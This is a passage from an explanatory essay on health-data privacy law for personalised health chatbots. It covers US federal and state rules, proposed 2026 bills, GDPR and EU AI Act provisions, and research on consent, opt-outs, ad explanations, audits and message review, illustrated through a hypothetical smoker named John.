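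Most commenters supported the 2024 changes. Some businesses argued that the FTC was exceeding the powers Congress had given it, and that its wording could make sellers of tennis shoes or shampoo count as health companies. Others warned that people already ignore breach notices and would ignore more of them. This is a good argument against relying on notices to protect people, since a notice arrives after the data has been shared. It is a weaker objection to the rule as a deterrent, because a company can avoid sending notices by not sharing the data.

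### What Washington and California add

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most organisations since March 2024, goes further. It covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, so the chatbot's guess that John is depressed counts even if it came from his typing. The company needs consent to collect health data beyond what the service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation, valid for one year, to sell it. Residents can sue over violations. The law applies to charities and businesses but not to government agencies.

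California's Consumer Privacy Act relies more on people opting out. It applies to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $27 million, so a small start-up may not be covered. It also lets companies use data only for the purpose they collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025) explains that California's attorney general used this principle against Healthline even though the company's privacy policy mentioned targeted advertising. No court has ruled on the argument, but the chatbot's owner would be unwise to assume that one sentence in a policy is enough.

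### Three bills in Congress

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* is the bill that deals most directly with chatbots. It would ban data brokers from selling or passing on people's health data, "declared or inferred", and ban anyone else from supplying brokers with it. Its definition of health data includes what people type into an AI system when they look for health information. Violators could pay up to 15 per cent of their parent company's annual revenue, and people could sue. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the House version in June 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version in July.

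According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, the bill would stop brokers from collecting health data, but its text bans only selling and other transfers. The bill defines a data broker as a company that sells or passes on data it didn't collect directly from the people concerned. The chatbot's owner collects John's data directly, so it isn't a broker and could keep using his conversations itself, though it couldn't sell them to a broker. An advertising company that uses the data to place adverts without passing it on may not be a broker either. If so, the bill would leave unrestricted much of the tracking that researchers have found on chatbots.

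The *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026) would cover the chatbot more fully. It would apply based on what the information is about, regardless of who holds it. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, John could see, correct and move his data, and have it deleted within 30 days. The company would need his written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing. A Senate committee approved the bill 22 to 0 in July 2026. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) reports that the committee added limits on how much data companies may collect and how long they may keep it, but dropped a requirement to notify people about wellness data.

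Much would depend on regulations that agencies would have 18 months to write and that courts might reject. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down a year-old rule giving extra protection to reproductive health records. The Petrie-Flom Center expects agencies that fear lawsuits to write narrow rules, which would probably give a step count the same default protection as a fertility log.

The SECURE Data Act, a general privacy bill from House Republicans, would require companies to get people's opt-in consent before processing sensitive data and to let them opt out of targeted adverts. It would also override state laws that relate to its provisions. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, expect this to displace state consumer privacy laws. California's privacy agency opposes the bill for that reason, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey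 Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026).

| Bill | What the chatbot's owner would need John's permission for | Could John sue? | State privacy laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Location Data Protection Act | Supplying his health data to a broker | Yes | Stay |
| Health Information Privacy Reform Act | Selling his data or using it for marketing | No | Stronger ones stay |
| SECURE Data Act | Processing sensitive data | No | Related ones go |

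None of the three proposals is law. If Congress passed only the last one, users in Washington could lose their current right to sue.

### When a guess about illness counts as health data in Europe

If the chatbot serves people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies wherever the company is based. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and for a commercial app the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. John's account of his nicotine addiction almost certainly counts as health data, but it is less clear whether an illness that the chatbot only infers does too.

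The EU's Court of Justice has read the law broadly. In a 2024 case about Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon, it held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. A probable link between the medicine and the buyer was enough. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

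Together, these judgments mean that the chatbot's owner can't avoid Article 9 on the grounds that its inferences are often wrong. If it labels John as the father of a child with asthma, the label is probably health data about the child, even if the patient is really his nephew. It remains unclear from the judgments how weak a clue can be and still count as health data. Almost any purchase reveals something about health, and a rule that treated a bar of chocolate like a prescription would be unworkable. A system designed to detect low mood from typing is an easier case, because its purpose in processing the data is to learn about someone's health.

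In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. A leaked draft would have kept the strict rules only for data that directly reveal an illness, so they would no longer have covered most inferences. The Commission left this change out of the published proposal. But the proposal would narrow what counts as personal data for companies that can't identify the people concerned. It would also let browsers send people's cookie choices automatically, and would bar websites from asking again for six months after a refusal.

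### Adverts, feeds and the ban on manipulation

The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses health data or other sensitive categories, even if the user consents. The chatbot's private conversations probably don't make it a platform, because a platform spreads its users' content to the public. But Facebook and TikTok are platforms, so the company couldn't pay them to show its adverts to people they had profiled as depressed. It could still pay for adverts beside articles about quitting, because placing those doesn't require profiling.

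The Act's definition of advertising includes paid messages with no commercial purpose, so the same ban applies when a health agency wants a platform to find gay men for a vaccination campaign. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This rule would let John switch off a personalised video feed, but it gives him no such right with a small chatbot.

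Li stresses in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots* that medical chatbots have to comply with both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned some systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

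The late-night message, which urged John to set a quit date when he was feeling low, would probably be legal under this test. It may have impaired his judgement, but setting a quit date seldom causes significant harm. If the chatbot used the same timing to persuade him to stop taking his antidepressants, the ban could well apply. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. An evening of low mood does not fall into any of these categories, although a serious mental illness might count as a disability. The law therefore permits a good deal that Susser and colleagues or Sunstein would call manipulation. Lawmakers had reasons to set a high threshold, since a ban on every hidden influence would be very hard to enforce, but it means that people must rely mainly on other safeguards.

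### Do people read what they agree to?

American and European law rely heavily on consent, which assumes that people know what they are accepting. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. Ninety-eight per cent missed clauses in the terms of service about passing data to employers and handing over a first-born child as payment.

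The students had little to lose, and patients might read more carefully when their health is involved. But Representative Cliff Bentz described the same habit at a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, saying he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill would let companies collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that few people read or understand these disclosures and that nobody can change them.

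The design of a consent notice also affects whether people agree. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 40 people as they browsed. Moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment was small, but a change that large suggests that many clicks on "accept" reflect the notice's design more than people's wishes. A health service that wants real consent could put both buttons on the first screen and ask about advertising separately from support for quitting.

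An opt-out works only if people use it and the company's software then stops sharing their data. Kelley Drye reports that California's investigators opted out of Healthline's data sharing in three ways, but 82 advertising trackers still ran. A reader would have seen only a message confirming her choice. Opt-outs may work well when somebody tests them regularly, but readers can't tell whether anyone does.

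### Explanations and switches

Telling John why he received a message helps him only if the explanation is complete. In 2018 Andreou and colleagues compared the targeting of real Facebook adverts with the explanations Facebook gave users. When an advertiser had selected several interests or traits, the explanation named at most one, apparently the most common. Facebook might therefore have told John that an advert aimed at parents interested in asthma was for parents, without mentioning asthma. Facebook has since changed its explanations, but any company that writes its own can leave out embarrassing details.

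In experiments that Kim, Barasz and John reported in 2019, people became less interested in a product when they learned that its advert relied on practices they disliked, such as tracking them on other websites or inferring facts about them. Practices they found acceptable did not have this effect. This supports explanations as a safeguard, because a company that must explain its practices honestly has a reason to drop those that people resent. It also suggests that regulators should specify what an explanation must contain.

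Knowing that a message draws on personal data may not be enough to resist it. People who learned that a chatbot was reading their heart rates found it less persuasive, but it changed their opinions about as much as before. John would be better protected if he could delete the system's guess that he is afraid for a child and see the messages change.

Such controls don't always work as labelled. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation analysed YouTube's recommendations to 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations similar to the video the person had rejected. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, and clicking "not interested" only 11 per cent. YouTube disputed the method and said that its controls weren't meant to block whole topics. Most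 users probably expect the controls to do more, and someone who has just had a miscarriage needs pregnancy advice to stop completely.

A simple system that chooses messages by rules can do better, because removing "pregnant" from the profile removes every message that depends on it. In a recommender that stores people as vectors, no single entry means "pregnant", so the designers would need to add a filter that blocks the topic. They should then test it from a user's account, as Mozilla did.

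### Safeguards that work without the user

Keeping health messages separate from advertising protects John without requiring him to read or click anything. If the chatbot's pages contain no advertising code and its servers send nothing to advertisers, he doesn't need to refuse cookies. No trial has tested whether this separation makes people more willing to use a service or helps them quit, but it is clear how it protects their data. It needn't make the messages worse, since PERSPeCT's designers found that ratings alone predicted as well as ratings combined with website visits.

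Trade associations told the FTC that limits on data sharing would undermine advertising-funded services and raise prices. This may be true for a commercial app. A tax-funded quitline doesn't need advertising revenue, but it may still use an outside company's code to count its visitors, and that code can send page titles just as a shop's tracker does.

When a language model writes each message, human reviewers can check only a sample. Suppose one message in 1,000 is dangerous. The chance that a random sample of 500 contains none is

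0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so reviewers would miss the problem more often than not. They would need about 3,000 messages for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one dangerous example. Reviewers do better to concentrate on risky cases, such as users who mention heart disease, pregnancy or self-harm. For those users the chatbot could also fall back on messages that a clinician has approved, which gives up some personalisation where a mistake would cost most. Sampling creates a privacy problem of its own, because reviewers read what people believed they were telling a machine.

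Outside audits have the best record of finding faults that companies missed or ignored. California's investigators found the 82 trackers, and one chatbot company changed its settings after researchers reported that it was leaking conversations. Such tests don't need the company's cooperation, since anyone can open an account and record what the browser sends. But these tests don't show what happens on the company's servers, so auditors would need legal powers to check how a profile is used or whether data has actually been deleted. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, but only of the largest platforms and search engines.

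Audits that a company arranges for itself are less reassuring. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Many of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell because the law left employers so much discretion over whether it applied to them. A law on health chatbots could avoid this by requiring every covered company to register.

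### What people will share for better advice

Cambridge University Press's *Apps are making personalised health advice possible* (2025) summarises a survey with about 1,000 responses from London and more than 1,000 from Hong Kong. People were more willing to use a personalised health app if they trusted medical advice, whether from an expert or from AI. They were also more willing if they felt they could understand and control how the app used their data, and limit access to parties they trusted. Respondents in Hong Kong were warier than those in London, particularly when a government agency or private company had developed the app or could see the data. Women were warier than men.

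The survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when an app asks for access. It also found only a correlation between control and willingness. Still, it suggests that people's willingness to trade health data for better advice depends so much on who is asking that few general answers exist.

The researchers recommend giving users finer control, partly because this would make them more willing to share, which is a different aim from protecting them. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people who felt more in control of publishing their information disclosed more sensitive facts, even when the risk of others seeing and using those facts stayed the same or increased. More privacy controls could therefore lead John to tell the chatbot more while its owner goes on sharing as much data as before. Designers who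 add controls should measure whether less data leaves the service, as well as whether users like the controls.

### Who loses when consent gets stricter?

Consent requirements can shut out people whom a health programme would help. In a randomised trial of 510 British patients with angina, a heart condition, researchers asked some patients to reply if they were willing to be contacted about a study, and told others that they would be contacted unless they refused (Junghans and colleagues, 2005). In the first group 38 per cent took part, compared with 50 per cent in the second. Those who opted in also tended to be less ill and were less likely to be receiving treatment for angina. A recommender trained only on smokers who opt in could similarly have the least data on those who most need help. The trial concerned recruitment to research, though, and the loss might be smaller among people already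 using an app.

Stricter rules can also favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology companies used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small companies than large ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the changes among advertising companies had not. The study is good evidence that privacy law can help large platforms, though the researchers found that consent requests did not cause the concentration.

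One public-health group told the FTC that uncertainty about when data still identify a person could discourage research. The Health Information Privacy Reform Act would tighten the standard for removing identities, so deleting a fixed list of details such as names and dates would no longer be enough. A small stop-smoking charity may give up on research because it can't pay an expert to certify its data as easily as a large company can. However, the bill exempts research approved by an ethics board from its limits on collecting and keeping data.

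Both sides can accept different levels of consent for different uses. John's chatbot can't help him without using what he tells it about smoking, and asking him to approve each such use would add clicks but little protection. Selling his answers, or using them to advertise something else, doesn't help him quit, and the programme could ask separately about those uses without losing participants if refusing left the service unchanged. The GDPR already makes a similar distinction by allowing some processing for medical care or public health without consent, under professional secrecy or other legal safeguards. A national quitline might use those exceptions, but a commercial app that also sells nicotine gum would generally have to ask for consent.
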